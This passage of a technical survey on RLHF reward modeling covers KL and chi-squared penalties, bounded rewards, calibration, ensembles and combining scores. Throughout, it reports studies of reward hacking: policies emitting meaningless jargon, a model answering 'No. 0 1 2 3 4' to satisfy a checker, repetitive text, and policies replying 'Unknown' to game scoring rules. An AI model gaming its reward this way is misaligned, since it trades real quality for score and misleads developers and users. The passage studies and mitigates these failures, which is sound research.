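where z is π(y)/π₀(y). For large z, the first term dominates, so z grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. If rewards span a range R, no response becomes more than roughly 1 + R/beta times as likely, compared with up to exp(R/beta) under the KL penalty alone. For the log-odds of A, B and C with beta at 0.5, the two limits are about 15 and a million.

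Adding this penalty to the log-odds reward in our example, with C still overrated, gives 66% truly good responses with beta at 1, 78% at 0.5 and 76% at 0.1. The share peaks at about 86%, near a beta of 0.3, compared with 69% for the KL penalty alone. With beta at 0.01, the share is again 20%. The stronger penalty gives much of the benefit of a bounded reward, and fails in the same way when beta is too small.

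Huang and colleagues explain why the chi-squared penalty suits learned rewards in particular. A reward model learns from responses that the reference policy wrote, so its training data contains few of the responses that policy rarely writes. Huang and colleagues prove that the model's average error on a new policy's responses is at most roughly its error on the training distribution times the square root of one plus the chi-squared divergence. So the penalty is larger where the score is less reliable.

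In one of their examples, the reference policy writes a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It also writes two rare responses, each with probability 0.05, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Everything else is worth 0. The comparisons include neither rare response, so the data can't show which one is good. Suppose the reward model rates the worthless one higher. With beta at 0.1, the KL policy then writes that response 94% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.03. Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers the frequency to 26% and raises the average to 0.36. A larger beta would also make the KL policy write the worthless response less often, but it would keep the policy closer to the reference.

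Their method, a variant of DPO, has a proven bound on how far it falls short of any other policy. The bound shrinks as 1/√n for n comparisons, and depends on how well the data covers that one policy rather than every policy the model could represent. The proof assumes that Bradley-Terry holds, that true rewards lie within a known range R and that the model can represent the optimal policy. The bound also includes a factor of e^(2R), which is over a million when R is 7. It shows that the method improves with data, but its value would be too large to be useful for scores as spread out as those of A, B and C.

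### Log-sigmoid and sigmoid rewards in training

Wang and colleagues tested their log p reward in 2024 by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful or harmless. They trained a 220-million-parameter reward model on half of a dataset of human preferences, and the policy on prompts from the other half. For helpfulness, a response counted as "good" if it beat about 85% of the starting model's responses to the prompt. For harmlessness, it had to beat a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that".

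The experiment compared policies trained with different KL penalties at similar distances from the starting model. At every distance, the log p reward did better than the raw score, as judged by both a larger reward model and a separate language model. The language model's judgment is better evidence, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preferences as the smaller one and could share its errors.

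The policies trained on raw scores also relied more on shortcuts. They more often formatted helpful answers as lists and answered harmful requests by advising the user to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Training on log p produced fewer responses with very high or very low scores, as we would expect from a reward that gives little credit for improving an already good response.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the transformation separately on the helpfulness task. Subtracting the reference response's score without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the theory predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference score of 0 gave worse results than the raw score. A Bradley-Terry score of 0 has no fixed meaning, so this reward saturates too early on some prompts and too late on others. The result suggests that bounding the reward helps only if it levels off around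 a sensible score for each prompt.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared more transformations in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. To compute their preferred reward, they subtract a reference response's score from the response's score, take the sigmoid, and average the result over ten reference responses from the starting model. This is the reward p, with "good" defined as beating a typical response from the starting model. In the main experiment, they trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on about 33,000 examples with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward model matched about 70% of held-out preferences.

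After each policy had trained for one pass through the data, another language model compared its answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The win rates below are adjusted for length because judges tend to favor long answers. MT-Bench scores answers to two-turn conversations out of 10.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 50.0% | 4.56 |
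| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Divided by the running standard deviation, after subtracting the mean | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled so that the running minimum is 0 and the maximum is 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Optimizing the raw score ruined the model. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one policy produced meaningless text full of technical and aerospace terms. Bounding the reward clearly helped, except with the clipped reward, which did no better than the raw score. This may be because the clipping limits followed the running mean, so a policy that pushed its scores up also raised the upper limit.

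### Is it the probability or the scale?

These results don't fit well with the idea that a reward works because it is a probability. The log-sigmoid is the reward that conditions the policy on "good", but it did much worse than the sigmoid. Min-max rescaling, which maps the lowest score so far to 0 and the highest to 1, came within four percentage points of the sigmoid even though its output has no meaning as a probability.

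Dividing every reward by 10 has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying beta by 10. When Fu and colleagues kept the raw score and raised beta from 0.01 to 0.1 in another experiment, the final score was lower and the win rate was higher. Much of the benefit of min-max rescaling may therefore come from weaker optimization. Dividing by the standard deviation also rescales the reward, but probably much less, since the range from lowest to highest score usually covers several standard deviations.

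The optimal policies can't explain the differences in the table either. At the experiment's beta of 0.005, even with the sigmoid reward, raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 makes a response e⁹⁸ times as likely, so the optimal policy would write almost nothing but the highest-scoring responses. The differences in the table reflect how far and how steadily each policy had moved when training stopped.

Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward a response will earn. The policy learns from the difference between the actual reward and this prediction. Very large rewards make the prediction harder to learn, and the resulting errors cause large, erratic changes to the policy. Fu and colleagues prove that bounded rewards limit the variance in what the critic is trained to predict, and they found that its loss was smaller and steadier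 with the sigmoid.

Tests on other models support this explanation. With PPO on a second dataset, the win rate of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma2 eventually fell to zero when it was trained on the raw score, and Llama 3.1 8B also collapsed. Both remained stable with the sigmoid. So the problem isn't limited to very small models, though Qwen3-4B improved gradually with either reward.

GRPO provides a more direct test because it has no critic. It subtracts the mean reward of the responses to a prompt and divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying all the rewards by a constant barely changes what the policy learns. If the sigmoid helped only through scale and the critic, its advantage should disappear under GRPO. It largely did for the two Gemma2 models. For Qwen3-4B, the raw score finished slightly ahead, with a win rate of 84% against 81%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from 68%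 to 52% with the raw score and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. The shape of the reward seems to have mattered for this model, although the sigmoid reduced overoptimization without eliminating it.

The shape also mattered in a longer run of the original PPO experiment, where the win rate for min-max rescaling declined during a second pass through the data while the sigmoid's stayed high. Above about 0.8, the reward model's probabilities stopped tracking the judge's win rates, so when the reward flattens out there, the policy gains less from unreliable differences. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid barely improved the best checkpoint of each run. It mainly gave developers more time to stop before quality fell. They also found that DPO did well on the same preference data, reaching about 74% for Llama 3.1 8B, well above both GRPO policies.

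In *SHIFT*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell the motion in real videos from the motion in generated ones, then rewarded a video model for output that looked real. Training stalled when the reward was the classifier's probability, which is the sigmoid of its log-odds. Using the log-odds themselves worked better, with a limit on how far above or below average a video could count.

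Suppose four generated videos have log-odds of −9, −8, −7 and −6. These are evenly spaced, but the corresponding probabilities all lie between 0.0001 and 0.0025. The method subtracts the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the policy gets almost no signal about which video is best. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the policy started as a copy of the model that wrote the reference responses, so its probabilities started near 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest. When they shifted the sigmoid so that training started on its flat part, early progress was slow.

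Both studies therefore support using a reward that distinguishes between the responses the policy currently writes and limits the credit for extreme scores. Centered probabilities often do this in preference learning, and clipped log-odds can do it for a classifier that easily detects generated output. The probability reading predicts that a bounded reward will help, but rescaling and clipping can give much of the same benefit without interpreting the score as a probability.

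### Bounded rewards for the wrong hypothesis

Bounding the reward doesn't help if the reward measures the wrong thing. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied requests with added constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. The reward was the share of constraints a response met, which is always between 0 and 1, and the program computed it correctly. Across five model setups with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, training with GRPO raised constraint satisfaction from 27% to 45%, but the average quality of the answers, as rated by a language model, fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

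Leading models without this training already had the problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a substantive explanation, but when asked to include exactly five numbers, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which met the constraint.

Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. For a request x and a constraint c, the probability of a response y given both is proportional to P(c|x, y) × P(y|x). The program checks the first factor, whether the response meets the constraint, but ignores the second, how natural the response would be as an answer to the request alone. A KL penalty can supply such a factor through the reference policy, but its weight was only 0.001, so in the optimal policy a reward difference of 1 could offset a probability ratio of e¹⁰⁰⁰ under the reference policy.

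Adding the log-probability of the response to the reward as a fix caused a new form of overoptimization. The policies learned to repeat phrases, because repetitive text is highly predictable. Yoon and colleagues therefore set a target range for the average log-probability per token, using two responses written before training, one with the constraint and one without. A response within the range gets a small bonus if it meets any constraints, and a response above the range gets nothing. With this reward, constraint satisfaction rose to 35% and quality stayed at 4.6. The policies met fewer constraints than with the original reward but still answered the questions.

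Other remedies correct the scores during training. In our example, they would lower the score of C once the policy started writing it often. Ye and colleagues keep retraining their classifier on the video model's latest output. When they rewarded short-term motion without this or any of their other safeguards, the motion rating rose from 86 to 91, but a standard measure of the videos' distance from real ones also rose, from 396 to 503. Adding retraining to a version that already had one safeguard reduced the distance from 472 to 451. The full method, which also rewarded long-term motion, brought it to 402.

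Baldo and colleagues use a language model to search responses during training for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to reward. The language model writes a penalty for each habit, and a judge applies the penalties to every new response. Without the penalties, such habits spread to most responses and even to the reasoning of the model being trained, which the reward model didn't score. The penalties allowed longer training and improved results on outside benchmarks. They still helped after the reward model was trained on examples of these habits.

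### Best-of-N selection

How we read a single score doesn't affect best-of-N selection, because p, log p and log-odds all rank the responses in the same order. In our example, the system returns C whenever at least one of the N samples is C. The share of returned responses that are truly good rises from 55% with one sample to 80% with 19, then falls to 49% with 100 and 20% with 1,000. Rerankers that score thousands of documents can fail in the same way.

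The reading does matter for soft best-of-N, which picks one of the samples at random with probabilities proportional to exp(r/beta). A batch of 100 samples typically contains 89 A's, 10 B's and one C. Ordinary best-of-N would return C. With log p as the reward and beta at 0.1, soft best-of-N would return C 10% of the time and a B 89% of the time. With log-odds as the reward and the same beta, it would almost always return C.

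As N grows, soft best-of-N approaches the optimal KL-regularized policy, and the KL divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/N. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) builds on this method and uses a small set of prompts with known correct answers to set each score's weight. With one reward model, this partly amounts to choosing beta by true quality instead of by the reward score. The weight can be negative if a reward model tends to prefer wrong answers. In experiments on visual questions and math problems, calibrating the weights made selection more robust to a faulty reward model.

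Combined rewards are also an exception for ordinary best-of-N, because transforming two scores before adding them can change which response has the highest total. When Wang and colleagues selected from up to 191 responses for both helpfulness and harmlessness, adding the two log p rewards beat a weighted sum of the raw scores. They attribute this gain mainly to how the scores combine, since selection at this scale caused little overoptimization.

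## What does a high score say about confidence?

A stated probability of 0.99 can report at least four different things, and each needs its own check.

| What 0.99 may report | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who prefer the output | 99 of 100 people prefer it, and would again if asked | Ask many people, each more than once |
| Chance that one annotator chooses it | One person picks it 99 times in 100 and slips once | Ask that person repeatedly |
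| The model's certainty about its own prediction | More training data would almost certainly leave the prediction where it is | Add data and see whether the prediction moves |
| Probability that the output is good | Of 100 similar answers, 99 are correct | Check the answers against the facts |

The four can differ. If few readers notice the error in a fluent proof, 99% of people may prefer it even though it is wrong. One annotator's verdict is also only a limited guide to another's. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, two of the researchers independently judged the same 200 comparisons and agreed on 78% of them.

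Suppose a reward model gives a probability of 0.5 to two different pairs of responses. For one pair, it has learned from 1,000 labels on nearly identical pairs, and 500 went each way. For the other, it has no relevant data and treats every preference rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. As a forecast of the next label, 0.5 is right in both cases. But if ten new annotators all choose the first response in each pair, Bayes' rule raises the probability to only 0.505 for the well-studied pair and to 0.92 for the unfamiliar one. Researchers use "epistemic" for uncertainty that more data would remove and "aleatoric" for the rest.

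A well-fitted reward model trained on pooled preferences gives unanimous pairs a probability near 1, so *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes too far in arguing that such a model can't tell unanimous agreement from an even split. But the model's probabilities can't show why annotators are split. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when data can separate lasting differences between people from ties that annotators couldn't report because they had to pick a winner.

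### Measuring and repairing calibration

Some uses need a trustworthy probability, such as blocking unsafe outputs or deciding which model should handle a request. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), these uses need an extra calibration layer on top of a Bradley-Terry model. We can use held-out comparisons to test the probabilities computed from the Bradley-Terry model's score gaps.

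The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. We sort the predictions into bins by stated probability and find the difference in each bin between the average prediction and the share that came true. We then average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Suppose one bin has 600 predictions that average 0.60, and 57% come true, while another has 400 that average 0.90, and 80% come true. The error is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.058.

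When calibration is measured on pairs, the order of the responses matters. If a dataset always lists the preferred response first, "first is preferred" is always true, and even a perfectly calibrated model looks badly miscalibrated. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, therefore includes each pair in both orders.

A model can have a low calibration error without being useful. For example, one that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 has a calibration error of zero. Errors can also cancel within a bin. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day. If it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, the forecasts look calibrated on average but are wrong for both. In the paper's tests of reward models on RewardBench 2, better calibration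 was strongly but not perfectly correlated with higher accuracy.

The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides every score gap by one number, τ, chosen to fit held-out comparisons. With τ at 2, a gap of 4.6 shrinks to 2.3, and the predicted probability falls from 0.99 to 0.91. Best-of-N selection doesn't change, and training a policy on the scaled scores has the same effect as training it on the raw scores with a larger beta.

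Isotonic regression is more flexible than temperature scaling but needs more data. It maps each score gap to a probability based on observed win rates, requiring only that the probability never fall as the gap grows. Suppose small, medium and large gaps are equally common and have win rates of 62%, 58% and 90%. Isotonic regression averages the first two to 60% and keeps the third at 90%. It can correct a model that is overconfident in one range of gaps and underconfident in another.

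In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) applied both repairs to a model that scores camera images of a robot arm. The model learned from pairs of images from 24 tasks, mostly simulated benchmarks, and a known reward function determined which image in each pair was better. The expected calibration error on test pairs was 0.043 after temperature scaling and 0.001 after isotonic regression. So a pairwise score can be turned into an almost perfectly calibrated probability, at least when the test pairs come from the same source as the pairs used to calibrate it.

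The model had learned to score opening a drawer. When Krack and colleagues tested it on a new task, closing a drawer, its pairwise accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51, partly because the true reward for closing is almost all-or-nothing while the model's scores change gradually. They didn't report calibration for this task, but at 51% accuracy a calibrated model's confidence would have to average close to 0.5. A correction fitted to familiar tasks can't account for that drop in accuracy.

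Better labels can prevent some miscalibration. Hahami and colleagues object that the Bradley-Terry loss treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference alike, but this happens mainly because developers reduce several votes to a single winner. Training on every vote separately recovers both percentages. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) keeps the information by using the share of votes as the label.

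### Why calibration fails under optimization

In Fu and colleagues' experiments, when the reward model's probabilities rose above about 0.8, they stopped matching an outside judge's win rates and reward hacking began. The match was worse overall for methods that altered the reward model itself than for methods that transformed its scores.

Suppose a well-calibrated reward model gives about 0.99 to 10,000 of the reference policy's outputs, and 100 of them are bad, as calibration predicts. Suppose also that all 100 bad outputs contain the same impressive-looking formula, which appears in only 2 of the good ones. A policy that learns to include the formula every time will keep scoring about 0.99, but 98% of its outputs will be bad.

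A small difference in score can be enough to shift the policy toward bad outputs that share a formula. Suppose outputs with the formula score 0.991 and the others score 0.990, a difference of about 0.1 in log-odds. With log-odds as the reward and a KL penalty coefficient (beta) of 0.01, the optimal policy raises the formula's share of these outputs from 1% to more than 99%. With the probability itself as the reward and the same beta, the share stays near 1%. If the bad outputs had no common feature that a network could learn, the policy couldn't learn to favor them under either reward.

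In theory, a perfectly calibrated score would stay calibrated under KL-regularized optimization. For a given prompt, the optimal policy multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that depends only on the score. Outputs with exactly the same score therefore keep their relative probabilities, and the share of them that is good doesn't change. But a test on held-out data can't establish calibration at every exact score for every prompt, because it averages over score bins and prompts and gives almost no weight to outputs the reference policy rarely produces. Actual training can also change the relative probabilities of outputs with equal scores.

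A standard calibration test can miss a large error on a rare output, such as C in the earlier example. C's stated probability was 0.999 and its true probability was 0.2, but the reference policy wrote it only 1% of the time, so the expected calibration error on that policy's outputs is 0.008, which looks excellent. With the log-odds reward and beta at 0.5, the optimal policy writes C 91% of the time, and the expected calibration error on its outputs is 0.73.

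Developers can catch such a failure by labeling a few of the new policy's outputs. If 99% of the outputs were actually good, a sample of 20 would contain 3 or more bad ones only about once in 1,000 tries. Developers can then refit the calibration, but the new fit describes the current policy and will go out of date as training continues.

### Distributions over scores

A reward model can also return a probability for each possible score. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* does this for whole-number ratings from 1 to 9, using the language model's probabilities for those digits. Its predicted probability that response y beats response y′ is the probability that a rating drawn for y is higher than one drawn for y′. To get a single score for a response, it averages the ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

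A second version adds labels of "bad", "normal" or "good", and training pushes each response's ratings into the matching third of the scale. The calibration test grouped the ratings into these three levels and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. The expected calibration error was 26.7% for the language model without reward training, 10.6% after training on comparisons and 5.2% with the quality labels. This is good evidence that labeling responses individually helps, although the second version had an advantage because it was trained on the same three levels as the test.

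The paper interprets a wide distribution as low confidence and several peaks as disagreement among annotators. Comparisons alone don't support that interpretation. Suppose annotators split evenly between two responses. The model fits the labels perfectly if one response always gets a rating of 5 and the other is equally likely to get 1 or 9. It fits just as well with the two distributions swapped, so we can't tell from the labels which response is divisive. Giving both responses a flat distribution over all nine ratings would be a natural way to express ignorance, but it fits worse because the two ratings would tie 11% of the time and the loss counts a tie as a failed prediction.

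*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tests more directly whether its score distributions reflect disagreement between people, by comparing them with datasets in which several people judged the same responses. It finds that distributions with more than one peak are more common where people disagree more. So on average, multiple peaks give some indication of disagreement.

### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

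Developers most often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several reward models from different random starting points and treating disagreement among them as a sign that the data doesn't determine the score. Bradley-Terry scores include an arbitrary constant, so two models can predict identical preferences and still give a response very different scores. *RewardUQ* therefore penalizes each model when its scores for a pair of responses have a sum far from zero.

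A policy can then train on a cautious combination of the scores. In 2024, Coste and colleagues proposed using the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are approximations or limiting cases of their cautious reward, −beta log E[exp(−r/beta)]. This reward approaches the mean as beta grows and the lowest score as beta approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2 beta.

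For example, suppose eight of ten members give a response a score of 5 and two give it 0. The mean and variance are both 4.

| Beta | Cautious reward | Mean minus variance/(2 beta) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −16 |

At a beta of 0.1, the variance formula gives a value far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this but still recommend the formula as the default for small ensembles, which have too few members to estimate the shape of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%. Since developers often use betas well below 0.1, choosing the strength of the penalty separately from beta would be safer, and Hahami and colleagues also allow this.

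The main objection to ensembles is that their members share errors. If annotators tended to prefer answers with long lists, ten models trained on their labels will all overrate such answers. Because the scores agree, their variance will be small, and none of the three rules will correct them. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the members shared errors.

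Fu and colleagues also tested WARM, a related method that averages the weights of several reward models to make a single one. A policy trained on an average of five models won 61% of comparisons with the starting model after one pass through the data, while a policy trained on one model's raw score won almost none. The WARM policy's win rate declined during a second pass. Averaging the weights also leaves only one score, so training can't penalize disagreement between the models.

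Disagreement within an ensemble can reflect disagreement among annotators rather than missing knowledge. Thies and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Halpern and others trained an ensemble to match the split of opinion among annotators. Penalizing disagreement among its members would steer the policy away from divisive responses, even if there was plenty of data about them.

The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes Bayesian reward models, which keep a probability distribution over their weights. This resembles Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with network weights in place of reward functions. The version that needs the least compute keeps a distribution only over the weights of the last layer, which computes the score as a weighted sum of features. In the simplified form that *RewardUQ* tests, suppose each weight starts with a variance of 1. If 99 training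 pairs differ by 1 on some feature and on nothing else, the variance of that feature's weight falls to 1/100. If no training pair differs on a feature, its weight keeps a variance of 1, so responses that depend on that feature get uncertain scores. The method fails if a strange response happens to have familiar features.

*RewardUQ* compared this method with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to vary its scores. It trained them on three datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, using language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. A model counted as confident about a pair when its ranges for the two scores didn't overlap. It did well if it was often confident when right and seldom when wrong.

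The Bayesian last layer came first in most settings but lost to an ensemble on one dataset. Both methods leave the underlying language model unchanged, and the choice between them mattered less than whether that model had already been trained as a reward model. All four methods had calibration errors below 0.1 at the two model sizes where calibration was measured. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found clearer differences on simulated control tasks, where two of its five methods were better calibrated than the rest. Neither result shows which estimates would remain reliable when a policy optimizes them, and *RewardUQ* deliberately left out reinforcement learning.

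### When the policy states its own confidence

A language model can state how likely its own answer is to be correct. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward accurate confidence estimates, and rewarding agreement with users might make those estimates less accurate. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this by rewarding an 8-billion-parameter model for accepting wrong answers. The trained model's calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model. Random variation alone would produce a difference at least that large 38% of the time, so despite the paper's title, the experiment doesn't establish that this training harms calibration.

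Developers can reward honesty with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the highest expected score for stating its true probability. For a stated confidence c, the Brier score is −(1 − c)² if the answer is correct and −c² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being correct is p, the expected score is highest at c = p, where it equals −p(1 − p). The log score, which is log c for a correct answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one, is also highest in expectation at c = p. Bradley-Terry training maximizes the log score.

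A policy can choose the answer its confidence is scored on, whereas a weather forecaster can't choose the weather and a reward model can't choose which response annotators prefer. If the policy's best answer has a 70% chance of being correct, giving that answer and stating 70% confidence earns an average Brier score of −0.21. Giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero earns 0, the highest possible score.

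Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer removes the incentive to be wrong on purpose. The expected reward for an honest forecast becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the answer most likely to be correct always has the highest expected reward. But this fails if the Brier score is weighted too heavily. If it counts double, the expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5, so on hard questions the policy would again do better by being wrong on purpose. With the log score and a correctness reward of 1, this happens whenever p is below about 0.65.

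Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards are safe in general. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. If the model honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its expected reward changes with p at a rate of f(p) − g(p), so a correct answer must never earn less than a wrong one at the same confidence. Under a proper scoring rule, f never falls as confidence rises and g never rises, so it is enough to check confidences near zero, where f − g is smallest. The Brier score alone fails this test because, at zero confidence, it gives −1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Adding 1 for correctness makes both rewards 0, so the combined reward passes.

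They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each reward on math problems and on questions about supplied texts. In one version of the text questions, they removed two of the texts at random, which made some questions much harder. The table shows how often the trained model answered correctly.

| Reward | BigMath, medium | DeepMath, medium | Missing sources, easy | Missing sources, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
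| Correctness only | 75.5% | 39.4% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Log score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log score | 69.8% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness + twice the Brier score | 75.2% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + Brier score | 74.8% | 38.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

Training on either scoring rule alone reduced accuracy to almost zero, and some policies replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Adding the correctness reward to the Brier score restored accuracy to nearly the level reached by training on correctness alone. The two unsafe mixtures did more damage on the hard questions with missing sources than on the easy ones, as the theory predicts.

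The collapse on DeepMath goes further than the theory requires, because the model probably had a better than 0.65 chance of answering some of those problems correctly. A policy that has learned to reply "Unknown" probably stops producing real answers, so it never receives the higher reward they would earn. Giving the log score about a fifth of its weight avoided the problem, since a wrong answer like "Unknown" then earns more on average than a real attempt only when p is below about 0.5%.

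Some safe rewards also worked better than others. On BigMath, the policy trained only on correctness was the most overconfident, while the one trained on correctness plus the Brier score was well calibrated. Training with a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, which also satisfies the general condition, cut accuracy on medium DeepMath problems from 39% to 23%. The condition removes the incentive to answer wrongly, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce the best policy.

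Even a calibrated confidence score predicts only how an answer will be graded. Tan and colleagues warn that grading mistakes can carry over into the stated confidence. If a reward model did the grading, a perfectly calibrated 0.99 would mean a 99% chance that the reward model grades the answer as correct, whether or not it is.

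## How should scores for several qualities be combined?

Developers usually want a response to have several qualities, such as being helpful, harmless and accurate. They often train a reward model for each quality and add up the scores. Which numbers they should add depends on what the scores mean.

### Three sums for the same two responses

Wang and colleagues give an example with two responses and two qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The first response has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference for each quality. The second has a 0.45 chance for helpfulness and a 0.99 chance for harmlessness.

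In log-odds, the first response scores 2.20 on each quality, and the second scores −0.20 and 4.60. Both pairs add up to 4.4, so training on the sum of log-odds favors neither response. But if the two judgments are independent, the first response has a 0.81 chance of passing both, compared with 0.45 for the second. With beta at 1, training on the sum of log-probabilities instead multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by 1.8, relative to the reference policy.

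If each quality has value even without the other, we can instead treat the scores as utilities, multiplying each probability by the value of that quality and adding the results. If both qualities have a weight of one half, the first response has a utility of 0.90 and the second 0.72. If harmlessness is worth more than five times as much as helpfulness, the second response has the higher utility.

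| What we add | When this is right | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | The scores are independent evidence about one hypothesis | 98.8% likely to be true, from even prior odds | 98.8% |
| Log-probabilities | Several hypotheses must all hold | 81% likely to pass both | 45% |
| Weighted utilities | One quality can make up for another | Worth 0.90 | Worth 0.72 |

The first row would apply to two checkers who examine the same answer for correctness. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, the checkers make independent errors, and each is six times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one. One approval raises the odds from 1:4 to 6:4, a probability of 0.6. A second raises them to 36:4, or 0.9. Adding the log-odds of the two 0.6 probabilities would give only 0.69, because it counts the prior odds of 1:4 twice. If the second checker copied the first,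 the probability would stay at 0.6.

### Passing every test

Wang and colleagues extend their log p reward to several qualities by adding up log p for each one (Theorem 2). The sum is the log-probability that the response is good in every respect, if the judgments are independent given the prompt and the response. Under this condition, helpfulness and harmlessness can still be related across responses.

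The assumption hardly matters in the example above. Whatever the correlation between the judgments, the first response passes both tests with a probability between 0.80 and 0.90, and the second with a probability between 0.44 and 0.45. The assumption matters much more when annotators are divided. Suppose half of them find a blunt medical answer helpful and half find it harmless. The product is 0.25, but the true chance of passing both tests is 0.5 if the same people hold both views, and 0 if nobody does. If the same people do hold both views, adding log-probabilities would wrongly rank the blunt answer below one that passes each test independently with probability 0.6, and so has only a 0.36 chance of passing both.

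Multiplying the probabilities that a response meets each criterion assumes that the criteria are independent, so the result is too low when some are near-duplicates. A response with a 0.9 chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria has about a 0.35 chance of meeting them all, but if the ten are rewordings of one criterion, the chance should still be 0.9. Developers could avoid assuming independence by asking annotators whether a response is good in every respect, but they would need new labels whenever the list of qualities changed.

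In their 2024 experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a small model to be both helpful and harmless. They compared the log p sum with the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. A response won if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median response on both qualities. The log p sum won more often at every distance from the starting model. This included short distances, where there was little overoptimization, so the way of combining scores probably mattered, as in their best-of-N test. The log p sum also kept a response's two scores closer together, while training on raw scores often raised one and lowered the other. Winning required doing well on both qualities, which is what the log p sum is designed to achieve, so the experiment doesn't show whether users would prefer the results.

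OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1 (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). A response with a severe safety violation gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is. Compared with models trained to refuse, the resulting models were more helpful overall and safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. But the new method also changed the example responses used in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

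### Adding energies

Adding energies multiplies the distributions they define, because exp(−E₁ − E₂) is exp(−E₁) times exp(−E₂). *Compositional Visual Generation and Inference with Energy Based Models* (2020) uses this to generate faces with several attributes, such as black hair and a smile, by adding a separate energy for each. Dai and Du describe related operations, in which a soft minimum of two energies represents "or" and subtracting an energy represents "not".

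A product represents "and" correctly only if whatever the distributions share enters once. *Learning Energy-Based Models by Cooperative Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* (2023) derives this for two concepts c₁ and c₂ that are independent given an image x:

log p(x|c₁, c₂) = log p(c₁|x) + log p(c₂|x) + log p(x) + constant.

If we multiplied p(x|c₁) by p(x|c₂) instead, log p(x) would be counted twice. The same mistake is possible with policies. Suppose the reference policy writes Wang and colleagues' first response 10% of the time and the second 90%. Conditioning on "helpful" alone raises the first response to 18%, and conditioning on "harmless" alone lowers it to 9%. Multiplying these two policies and normalizing gives it 2%, but conditioning on both qualities should give it 17%. To correct this, we have to divide the product by the reference policy before normalizing.

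Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, give the general formula for a weighted sum of rewards with weights αₖ, where πₖ is the optimal policy for reward k alone:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 − Σαₖ) × Πₖ πₖ(y|x)^αₖ.

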